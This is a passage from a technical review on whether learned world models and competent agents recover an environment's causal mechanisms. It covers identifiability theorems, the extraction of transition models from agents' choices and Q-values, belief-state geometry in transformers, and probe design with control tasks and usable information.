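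Training never reaches the exact minimum, so the paper also bounds the recovery error. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the representation is off by ε, the squared error is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives a bound of about 1.7, because a quadratic feature is then almost as predictable as a linear one (ρ² = 0.980 against ρ = 0.990). The actual error can be lower than the bound, and in the paper's two-dimensional simulations recovery was best at high ρ.

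The simulations fit the theorem closely. A linear probe on the representation recovered the latent variables with an R² above 0.999 for every size from 2 to 2,048 dimensions, while a linear probe on the raw observations scored 0.73 to 0.78. (Tan and colleagues also used R² for PokeWorld, and 1 is perfect.) At 4,096 dimensions the score fell to 0.66, but larger training batches restored it to 0.999. The conditions were favourable because the encoder's architecture matched the function that scrambled the variables.

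### Two margins for worlds with actions

The LeJEPA theorem covers the state and how it changes without actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adds actions. In its setup, the next state is Az + Ba plus Gaussian noise, where z is the current state, a is the action, and A and B are matrices. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, the process is stationary, and each observation determines the state. An encoder produces an exactly Gaussian representation, and a continuous, sufficiently flexible predictor F outputs the expected next representation from the current one and the action.

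Every optimal solution provably has h(z) = Qz and F(h(z), a) = Q(Az + Ba) if the representation margin, which concerns the state, and the transition margin are both positive. The transition margin is the variance that actions still have once the state is known, measured in the direction where it is smallest.

To see why the second matters, take one variable that follows z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a on average, and a policy that always plays a = 0.5z. Every logged transition then satisfies z′ = 0.7z on average, and at least three models fit equally well:

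| Model | Prediction for the logged action, a = 0.5z | Prediction for a = 0 | Prediction for a = z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.4a (true) | 0.7z | 0.5z | 0.9z |
| 0.7z | 0.7z | 0.7z | 0.7z |
| 0.3z + 0.8a | 0.7z | 0.3z | 1.1z |

In the second model the action has no effect, and in the third its effect is twice as strong as in reality. More data from the same policy can't distinguish them, just as no one could learn from the careful operator's log what happens on a dry day without a button press.

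Any randomness in the actions separates the models in principle, but a small amount does so only weakly. Suppose the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the transition margin is 0.01. The model that ignores the action has an extra squared error of only 0.0016 on the logged data, compared with unavoidable noise of about 0.51. If we instead vary the action around its usual value with a standard deviation of 1, the extra error is 0.16, which is 100 times as large. In general, Zhang, Guan and colleagues construct a predictor whose error grows by a factor of one over the transition margin. They prove that the training loss barely penalises this predictor, but not that training will find it.

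The representation margin compares how predictable the real variables are with how predictable nonlinear features are. A variable's predictable variance is the fraction of its variance that the previous state and action predict. The margin is the smallest predictable variance minus the square of the largest, though the exact definition uses directions in state space rather than individual variables. If two variables have predictable variances of 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06 and the guarantee doesn't hold, because a quadratic function of the first variable can be more predictable than the second. An encoder with room for two features might then drop the second variable. With 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.14 and the guarantee holds.

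The LeJEPA theorem didn't need this condition because all its variables are equally predictable. When they aren't, the condition is strict. If the slowest variable in a scene has a predictable variance of 0.99, every other variable must have one above 0.98. Video of a nearly constant lamp and a fast-moving ball would probably not meet the condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang, Guan and colleagues trained networks on two-dimensional states observed through four nonlinear functions, with 100,000 transitions per run. They held one predictable variance at 0.6 and varied the other from 0.1 to 0.6. Errors fell smoothly as the second variance rose, with no jump at 0.36. One possible reason is that the square of a Gaussian variable isn't Gaussian, so the encoder can't output the square unchanged.

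The transition margin had a clearer effect. When the actions were a fixed function of the state, the networks predicted the results of logged actions well but those of other actions badly. As the policy became more random, the error on other actions shrank, and so did the error of a planner that used the network to choose among 210 action sequences.

### Recovering single variables

Under both theorems, the learned coordinates can still be mixtures of the true variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) gives conditions under which they are separated. Each of d latent variables has its own mechanism, which computes its next value from its causes in the previous state, the action and independent noise. The mechanisms need not be linear or Gaussian. The observation function is smooth and invertible. Training rewards accurate probabilities for the next representation, and also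 high entropy, which keeps the representation from collapsing. The predictor must also model the coordinates of the next representation as independent given the previous representation and the action.

The theorem's main condition is that 2d + 1 actions change the mechanisms of the d variables in sufficiently different ways. For each action, the slope and curvature of the log probability density at each variable's next value give 2d numbers. Subtracting the numbers for one baseline action from those for the other 2d actions gives a square matrix, which must be invertible. When the theorem's conditions hold, each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable, though the order is unknown.

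The proof relies on the learned predictor having no cross-terms between its coordinates. If those coordinates were mixtures of the true variables, cross-terms would appear as a weighted sum of the 2d slopes and curvatures, and this sum would have to be zero for every difference between actions. When the matrix of the resulting linear equations is invertible, all the weights must be zero, so nothing is mixed.

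The condition can fail even with the required number of actions. If the transitions are Gaussian, the curvature depends only on the amount of noise. Actions that shift the variables without changing the noise leave all the curvatures the same, so half the rows of the matrix are zero and the condition fails however many actions there are. Actions that change only the noise also fail, because each variable's slope differences are then a fixed multiple of its curvature differences. The condition therefore never holds in the worlds of the two-margin theorem, where an action adds Ba and leaves the noise unchanged.

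The proof also assumes that training reaches a theoretical lower bound on the loss. At that bound, the coordinates are uniform and independent of each other at any one moment. Each coordinate is a function of one true variable, so the true variables must also be independent at any one moment. A valve and the tank it fills, for example, are not independent, because the tank is usually full when the valve has been open. The exact guarantee therefore seems to exclude many of the causal systems it is meant for, and the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

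For the experiments, Liu and colleagues built A-JEPA, which uses the action to predict a mean and a variance for each coordinate. It replaces the entropy term with a comparison against representations from other transitions. To score the model, they matched each true variable with a different learned coordinate and averaged the absolute rank correlations, so a score of 1 means that every variable has its own coordinate. In simulations with five variables, the score rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven actions, but there was no sharp boundary at that number. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they hid more of the observed coordinates.

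Recovering the variables didn't fully recover the links between them. When the variable score was around 0.96, the best F1 for identifying which variables affect which was about 0.70. A mechanism probe on such a model could find clean variables and still get some of their causes wrong.

The group also tested A-JEPA on images from four simulated control tasks. In the runs used to choose the size of the representation, it scored 0.93 on a two-jointed arm, 0.87 on a task where a robot moves a cube and 0.62 on one where it pushes a T-shaped block. On the cube task, PLDM, another JEPA-style model, encoded almost all of the state but mixed the variables together. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state from PLDM with an R² of 0.989, but PLDM's score for separate variables was only 0.485.

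Their transfer test used RoboNet, a collection of recordings from real robots. They trained on three robots (Baxter, Kuka and WidowX), froze the models, and predicted 20 steps ahead for two others:

| Model | R² on Franka | R² on Sawyer |
|---|---|---|
| A-JEPA | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| PLDM | −8.7 | −13.3 |

LeWorldModel extends LeJEPA with a predictor that receives actions. The differences in score are large, but each model was tested on predicting its own encoding of the future frame rather than the robot's measured position. A representation that mostly encodes the background would be easy to predict and could score well without encoding how the arm responds. The test therefore shows that predictions remain stable on new robots, but it is only indirect evidence that the mechanism transferred.

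### What each ambiguity costs a probe

Suppose an action moves only the first of two variables, so its effect is (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation the effect is (0.71, 0.71), and the action appears to move both. An experimenter with labelled states can train a linear probe to reverse the rotation. Without noise, this takes about as many labelled states as there are variables. Applying the probe to the predicted effect then recovers (1, 0). The labels give only the value of each variable, so they don't reveal which variables the action moves.

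Without labels, every rotation of a representation is as good as any other, so there is no way to tell which variable an action affects. But rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't change the overall size of an action's effect or whether two actions push the state in the same direction. It also doesn't change the eigenvalues of A, which determine how quickly disturbances die out.

| Result | What stays unknown | Reading a variable, with state labels | Finding an action's target, without labels |
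|---|---|---|---|
| Still images only | Nonlinear scrambling | May need a large nonlinear probe | Not possible |
| LeJEPA | A rotation | A linear probe | Not possible, and the theorem has no actions |
| Two margins | One rotation, shared by state and dynamics | A linear probe | Not possible |
| 2d + 1 actions | Order, and a distortion of each variable | One coordinate, perhaps with a nonlinear function | Possible, but only as "coordinate 3" |

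Even in the last row, someone has to identify coordinate 3 as the valve by using a few labels or looking at what changes on screen.

Rotating the representation does no harm for some uses. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated space gives the same plans at the same cost, provided that the cost function doesn't change under rotation, as with straight-line distance to a goal. The cost function for the instruction "move the cup but keep the knife still" does change, because it depends on particular variables.

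### Unmixing a representation that is already frozen

For a Gaussian state, no statistic of the representations can identify the rotation, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the observations as well. If one variable affects ten pixels and another affects ten different ones, rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees makes each affect all twenty. The correct rotation is the one with the fewest links between coordinates and pixels.

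DSReg works on a frozen network without using labels or training a decoder. It first rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. At a set of sample points, it fits a small regression to the nearest neighbours to estimate how each part of the observation changes with the representation. It then searches for the rotation that makes these estimates as sparse as possible.

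The theorem requires that the representation is already correct up to a rotation, that effects do not cancel exactly, and that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed values. These sets may overlap, or one may contain the other, as when a lamp lights the whole scene and a ball covers part of it. On encoders trained from pixels, DSReg matched a method that used the true labels to find the rotation, while standard techniques such as principal component analysis left the variables mixed. When Zheng and colleagues gave two variables identical sets, DSReg could recover only the pair as a whole.

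Raw video may often come close to this failure, because over a whole recording an object's horizontal and vertical positions affect largely the same pixels. The experimenter may have to choose a different description of the image first. All the tests so far use simulated or rendered data. Since DSReg only rotates the representation, it can't recover a variable that is missing or has been distorted nonlinearly.

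Language models need a different source of information, because nobody has a Gaussian model of the concepts behind text. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use the model's behaviour. They group prompts by the response they produce. They assume that the log-odds of each group are linear in the concepts and that, for each concept, changing it alone can move a prompt between some pair of groups. They then train a small layer on top of the frozen activations to predict the group while keeping each such change to one coordinate.

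The experiment used short biographies, with gender and income level of the occupation as the two true concepts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.81 with these concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of rarely active features, reached 0.51 using their two most predictive features. But the behaviour labels were simulated from the two concepts, so the result measures how well the concepts can be recovered from activations and doesn't show what drives the model's real answers. The concepts also differ from the mechanisms of an outside environment, such as the wiring of a tank described in a prompt.

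### Actions outside the training data

The two-margin theorem gives the right prediction for every action, including very large ones, because it assumes idealised Gaussian noise, which gives every action some chance of appearing in the training data. A real motor has a limited range. If the training data contain only commands between −1 and 1, the theorem's argument fixes the predictor only within that range, and the prediction at 2 depends on the kind of function the network learns.

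In Zhang, Chen and Chen's experiments, ordinary networks with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, fit a cubic curve well inside the training range but poorly outside it. Replacing half of the activations in each layer with the identity function or a square greatly reduced the error outside the range. Both kinds of network fitted the training data, so the improvement came from making the true rule simple for the network to express. The same change helped a transformer predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects at new speeds and sizes.

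The theorem about 2d + 1 actions is less useful here because it treats actions as separate settings and assumes no relation between them. Trying eleven actions therefore gives no guarantee about the effect of a twelfth.

### How far real data meet the assumptions

The clearest test of a broken assumption uses Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on the same kind of images, but changed where the joint angles came from. When they drew the angles from the Gaussian process in their theorem, the angles predicted the representation with an R² of up to 0.95. The R² never exceeded 0.5 when they used recordings of a trained agent reaching for targets.

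That second figure overstates the loss for probing, because a probe predicts in the other direction, from the representation to the angles. With frames eight steps apart, a linear probe on the goal-directed encoder scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the two angles. With adjacent frames, it scored 0.71 on the first angle and about zero on the second.

Unequal predictability may explain part of this. Between adjacent frames, the first angle had an autocorrelation of 1.000 and the second 0.999. In a Gaussian world, a quadratic function of the first angle would then be at least as predictable as the second angle, so the representation margin would fail. But the same is true at eight steps (0.992² = 0.984, against 0.982), where the probe could recover both angles. The recordings also had non-Gaussian angles and joints that wrap around or hit their limits, so the experiment can't show which violated assumption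 caused the failure.

Klindt and colleagues recommend training data that resemble an even random walk through the state space, and the transition margin requires actions that the state doesn't determine. A skilled agent's behaviour meets neither condition, because the agent stays in a small, useful part of the space and mostly picks the best action for each state. Recordings of competent behaviour are therefore among the worst data for recovering a mechanism, though they are often the easiest to collect.

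Another assumption is that each observation determines the full state. The hidden valve and the drag of objects in PokeWorld both violate it. An encoder that receives several frames at once may recover some of these variables, but the assumption then applies to those frames together, which must contain enough information to determine the state.

The theorems also assume that the representation has enough dimensions for every variable. When Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer dimensions than the world had, it kept some variables nearly intact and lost most of the others. Which ones it keeps is an open question. A probe could therefore recover the tank level perfectly but fail to find the valve, even when the data meet every other condition.

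Sensor copies are a harder case. A gauge that always equals the tank level adds no new dimension to the data, so no encoder can give the two separate coordinates that vary independently. The theorems avoid the lower bound on probe error by assuming that such worlds don't occur. If the gauge lags but catches up within one frame, both seem to respond to the action in the same step, so the gauge looks like a second direct target.

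The true latent variables behind natural photographs are unknown. Klindt and colleagues trained linear probes to detect labelled factors of variation in ImageNet photos, and reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.68 with LeJEPA, compared with 0.56 from raw pixels. LeJEPA's result is still far from the near-perfect recovery in the simulations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own conditions are also hard to verify in real settings, because the process that generates the data is hidden.

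## Does good performance force a model to store the mechanism?

The theorems in the previous section assume a training objective, while other results assume a level of performance and hold for any training method. If an agent does well enough on enough different tasks, an observer can reconstruct the rules of its environment from its choices, so the agent must have information about those rules. But an agent that only has to maximise one reward can succeed with a model that is wrong about much of its environment. Researchers have proved both claims, which are compatible because they assume different tasks.

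### Adapting to known changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after being told how its environment has changed. A change can fix a variable at some value, shift it or flip it, or be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision. If the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions determine the causal graph over every variable that influences the utility, along with the graph's probabilities.

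A tank with an unreliable gauge illustrates the proof. The agent bets on whether the gauge reads full or empty, and earns 1 if it is right. An experimenter tells the agent that someone has filled the tank and, with probability 1 − q, has also held the gauge at empty. If the gauge of a full tank reads full 80% of the time when left alone, it now reads full with probability 0.8q. As q rises, the best bet changes from "empty" to "full" when 0.8q = 0.5, which is at q = 0.625. The experimenter doesn't know the 80%, but can find the q at which the agent's bet changes and calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the tank held empty might give a probability of 0.1. The experimenter would then know, from the bets alone, that the level affects the gauge.

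The inferred rate is less precise if the agent has some regret. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 might change its bet anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the inferred rate could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. This error may make weak causal links impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

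These results require that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine the utility. A bet meets this condition, but pressing the button to fill the tank doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such actions. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. The results have rare exceptions even when both conditions hold. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the agent cares only about the average, its decisions may carry no information about that variable.

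The most demanding condition is the range of changes the agent must adapt to, which has to include interventions on variables it can't observe. Few real agents face such a range, and an agent that adapts to fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal graph.

### Making an agent choose between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. The agent chooses an action based on its goal and the history so far, and always makes the same choice in the same situation. It fully observes the environment, which has finitely many states and rules that don't change over time. Every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions.

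A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

Suppose a pump fills an empty tank on 80% of attempts, and the agent can always drain the tank and try again. An experimenter offers two ways to achieve a goal:

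- take action a now, and then have the pump succeed at most k times in 50 attempts;
- take action b now, and then have it succeed more than k times in 50 attempts.

The opening action reveals only which option the agent chose. When k is 39, the second option has probability 0.58, so an optimal agent opens with b. When k is 40, the first option has probability 0.56, so the agent opens with a. The experimenter increases k until the choice changes, then divides k by the number of attempts, which gives 40/50 = 0.8. The same procedure works for every combination of state, action and outcome.

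If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt has two subgoals and the opening action adds one. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. Greater depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent at depth 1,001 that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent has the same error bound as an optimal agent at depth 101.

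The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the same depth of 101 and δ of 0.1 give an error bound of 0.015, which is larger than P. The agent could therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred valve failure as impossible and still meet the performance requirement.

The result also doesn't hold for agents that only pursue immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it has to achieve in the next step, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, so it will choose the pump over doing nothing whether the pump works 90% of the time or 2% of the time, as long as doing nothing works less often. It may still have a detailed model, but it doesn't need one to perform well.

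The extraction procedure was tested in random environments with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, all the agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from their training data. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents without a built-in model develop one.

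### Recovering transitions from Q-values

Many agents without an explicit model learn Q-values instead. A Q-value estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transition probabilities from these estimates. Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

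Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum is over possible next states s′. Here r is the reward for goal g, and V is the expected future reward from s′ under the agent's policy. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues take Q, the policy and the rewards as given and adjust a candidate P until the equation holds. They call this P-learning.

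For each state and action, every goal contributes one linear equation in the unknown probabilities. In a random environment with |S| states, |S| goals are enough if the equations are independent, as they are for almost all reward functions. Fewer are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. In a deterministic environment, one goal is usually enough, because the method only has to find the next state whose value matches the Q-value.

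Ordinary rewards can be an exception. Suppose a maze has a reward only at the exit. Under the best policy, a cell's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so you can't use Q-values to tell apart moves to two cells at the same distance. Adding a small random amount to each cell's reward almost always removes such ties. In random environments, however, a single reward function may not be enough, even with the Q-values for every policy and every discount factor.

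P-learning also worked with far fewer goals than the theorems for continuous environments require. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, to reach four positions with the fingertip. Four goals give four equations for the four unknowns in the next state, which are two joint angles and two joint velocities. The recovered model had a normalised squared error of 0.00012, although the error of the Q-values was 0.57. This is possible because P-learning depends on how Q-values relate across states, and these relations can be accurate even if the values are not. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal for new goals, including target joint velocities, which the original agent had never been rewarded for reaching.

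An experiment by Letcher and colleagues with MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, gives some reason for caution. One agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The researchers conclude that agents with different goals can encode similar models. But the models also share most of their errors, and some of those errors could come from the extraction method, which was the same for both agents.

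### What a perfect predictor has to distinguish

A similar argument applies to models that predict without acting. If two pasts lead to different futures, a predictor whose internal state is the same after both will make the same forecast for both, and at least one forecast will be wrong. An optimal predictor must therefore have a different internal state after each past.

Suppose a hidden switch is on for half of all tanks and never moves. The pump works on 80% of attempts if the switch is on and never if it is off. After one failed attempt, the probability that the switch is on is 1/6, so the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.13. After two failures, these probabilities fall to 1/26 and 0.03. An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish one failure from two. After any success, the switch must be on, so the predictor can ignore the order of earlier successes and failures.

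These probabilities for the hidden state, given everything observed so far, are called a belief state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows how to compute an equivalent vector by multiplying one matrix per observed symbol and rescaling the result. Pasts with similar vectors give similar probabilities for future symbols, so the vectors have a geometry that we can look for in a network's activations.

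In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of sequences generated by processes with hidden states. One of these processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief, a probability distribution over those states, is a point in a triangle. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal pattern. The researchers recorded the network's activations at every position and fitted a linear map from them to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, even though the network was trained only on the symbols.

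In Mess3 the hidden state changes over time under rules that are the same for every sequence, so the belief is only about the current state. The belief in the tank example is about a mechanism, because whether the pump works varies between sequences.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the work to language models that read a sequence in their prompt. The belief state was linearly decodable from their activations, and changing it altered the next-token prediction. But the correct next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the interventions may have worked only by changing the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. The paper leaves open whether the remaining information affects later predictions. The argument from optimal prediction doesn't settle this for a transformer, which has access to the whole sequence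 at every step. Its activations at one position don't have to contain everything that matters for later tokens.

Computational mechanics, the field behind much of this work, calls a group of pasts with the same future a causal state. The term is unrelated to interventions in Pearl's sense. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the same idea through reinforcement learning, where predictive state representations define a state by its predictions, and describes an extension to systems that receive inputs. For a system with actions, the predictor must distinguish two pasts if some sequence of actions would lead to different observations. If no available sequence would, as with the three tank wirings when the only choice is whether to press the button, even a perfect predictor does not need to distinguish them.

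### Different models with the same values

Planning often requires much less from a model than accurate prediction does. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A Bellman update takes a function that assigns a number to every state and computes the immediate reward plus the discounted average of that function over next states. A learner that uses its model only for these updates would do equally well with any equivalent model.

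Consider a tank that can be empty, half full or full. A half-full tank earns 0.5 per step and a full one earns 1, and both stay as they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, their total values are 5 and 10. An empty tank earns nothing, and running the pump on it costs 4.5. Here are two models of that pump:

| | Steady pump | Erratic pump |
|---|---|---|
| Result of running it once | always half full | full half the time, otherwise still empty |
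| Average value of the next state (empty = 0, half = 5, full = 10) | 5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Bellman update for running the pump | −4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0 | −4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0 |

Leaving the pump off also gives a value of 0, so the two models have the same values under every policy. They still describe different mechanisms, because the steady pump always moves the tank to half full and the erratic pump never does.

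An observer could tell the pumps apart from individual rewards, because only the steady pump leads to rewards of 0.5. The models are equivalent for planning, which uses averages, but they produce different data. The reward-equivalent pair in the section on the probe bound differs in this respect, because every policy there earns identical rewards.

A different goal can break the equivalence. If the agent values a full tank at 1 and anything else at 0, the average value after running the pump is 0 for the steady pump and 0.5 for the erratic one. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models. With enough independent policies and functions, only the true transition model remains. For a finite environment, this takes as many independent functions as there are states, the same number as in Letcher and colleagues' theorem for random environments.

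But most functions aren't the value of any policy in the actual task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm et al., 2021) therefore requires only that a model give the correct value for each policy in a chosen set. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set includes every possible policy, and planning with any of those models gives an optimal policy for the real environment. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects the values, the model can be completely wrong about how that part changes. The paper argues that the training loss of MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model, is approximately an upper limit on the model's error in these values.

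These results show only that high reward in the training task isn't evidence that a model has learned the background. A reward-trained network might still learn it correctly, because its architecture makes this easy or because another part of the loss rewards it.

### Accuracy on some transitions

Agents with many goals may also have accurate models of only part of their environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the requirement to perform well on every goal is unrealistic. They prove that there is no δ below 1 for which a suboptimal agent that bases its choices only on the goal and the current state meets the requirement at every depth. Small disadvantages compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete a subgoal once is less than 1% as likely to complete it 500 times. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who assume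 a fixed maximum depth, but it limits how far anyone can increase the depth to get a more accurate model.

Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on these goals, its choices determine the probability with an error on the order of 1/n + δ. In one comparison at n = 100, the error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 from Richens and colleagues' formula. An agent that must collect a key and open a door therefore needs accurate probabilities for those steps, but can be wrong about corridors it never uses.

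Their maze experiment had 625 states. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably collected the key and unlocked the door. But when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in Richens and colleagues' experiment, the agents planned with explicit models estimated from random exploration.

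The test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes, so it can't discover an unknown mechanism. It also rejects transitions where the agent's choices disagree with the true probability, so the lower error on certified transitions is partly a result of this selection.

Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can mislead. If an agent does badly on some set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal. Anyone who assumes the agent is competent might then accept the wrong model. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own incorrect beliefs, Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers those beliefs instead of the environment's real probabilities.

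### More tasks give a richer signal

Whether good performance forces a model to store the mechanism depends on what the agent has to do well. One reward function may leave many models equally good for planning. Adding goals gives these models different values, and adding changes to the environment can separate models that agree on every goal. In terms of the probe bound, training on more goals or environment changes enriches the learning signal, so fewer environments remain in the same equivalence class.

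The theorems about competent agents also don't guarantee that training will produce such an agent, because the training signal may not contain the necessary information. In Richens and Everitt's example, a classifier learns from pairs of features and labels, which usually don't reveal whether the features cause the labels or the reverse. But a classifier that performs well after any known change to either must have this information, so no training method can guarantee such performance from the pairs alone.

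The performance theorems are therefore compatible with the bound, because they show that broad competence requires information about the mechanism, while the bound limits how much of that information a given training signal can supply. Researchers can test an agent on only a small fraction of possible goals or changes. High scores on a few related tasks might be consistent with several mechanisms, and the theorems don't rule any of them out unless those tasks distinguish between them.

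### One transition model, two wirings

Even a perfect transition model may not identify an action's direct target. In the pump wiring, the button acts on the tank first, and in the dial wiring, it acts on the gauge first. If the tank and gauge both change within one time step, the two wirings have identical transition probabilities, so any plan works equally well in either.

Richens and colleagues make the general point for two variables in the same state. Almost all transition functions are compatible with either variable causing the other, and an agent can plan optimally for every goal using the transition function alone, so it doesn't need to know which variable changed first. An agent that adapts to changes in the environment does need to know this. For example, it needs this knowledge to bet on the tank level when someone presses the button while holding the gauge at empty.

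The two wirings would have different transition probabilities if the agent's actions included pressing the button while holding the gauge, or if a shorter time step let the model observe one variable change before the other.

### Information in behaviour and information in a layer

Richens and colleagues point out that a policy is a function of the network's activations, and conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model. This is true of the activations across all the goals the agent might receive, but a probe usually reads the activations from one input at a time. To find the pump's success rate of 0.8, the experimenter had to compare the agent's choices for many values of k. For any single goal, the activations need to contain only enough information to choose between a and b.

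In an extreme case, an agent could store the correct opening action for every goal in a huge table. The querying procedure would recover 0.8 from this table as accurately as from an agent that calculates probabilities. But no single entry contains the number, so a probe that reads one entry at a time couldn't find it. A trained network is unlikely to work exactly like this, since it has to share parameters between goals, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

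P-learning is similarly limited as evidence about activations. It fits a separate model to satisfy the Bellman equation, using Q-values from many states and goals along with the known rewards and policy. Its success shows that the Q-values constrain the dynamics, but not that a linear probe could read the next state from one of the Q-network's layers.

A probe can also detect a mechanism that querying the agent misses. The agent might represent the mechanism accurately in its activations but plan badly, so its choices don't reveal it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate an agent's knowledge for this reason.

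## How should a probe for mechanisms be built and checked?

A probe can find a mechanism that an agent's choices don't reveal. But because a probe is itself a trained predictor, its score depends on what it can learn from its labels as well as on what the representation contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information in language models' activations, and adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what the presence of information proves.

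### Separating the probe from the representation

Suppose we train a probe on activations from 30 tanks, with a hundred questions about each, and it identifies the correct wiring 90% of the time on new questions about the same tanks. The tanks also differ in colour, so a large probe could have memorised which wiring goes with each colour, such as a pump with the red tank.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this kind of memorisation with labels that are random but consistent. Each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For the tanks, we would give each one a random wiring label and use it for every question about that tank. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a large probe scores 90% on the real wirings and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity is 5 points.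 A linear probe that scores 80% and 35% has a selectivity of 45 points, so its lower score on the real wirings is better evidence about the representation.

High selectivity doesn't prove that the network inferred the wiring. A probe that inferred it from a plain record of presses and readings would also do well on real labels and badly on random ones. The control task is also useless when the test tanks are new to the probe, because nothing can predict a random label for an unseen tank.

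Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A frozen network computes its activations h(X) from the input X by a fixed rule, so for any property Y,

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The activations can't contain more information about a tank's wiring than the video or prompt they came from. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information as the input, even in an untrained network. The amount of information in a representation therefore can't show that the network has learned anything.

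The replies measure how easily a probe can get at the information. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, fix a family V of permitted probes and define

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h(X)).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a probe in the family can achieve without the representation, and H_V(Y | h(X)) is the lowest with it.

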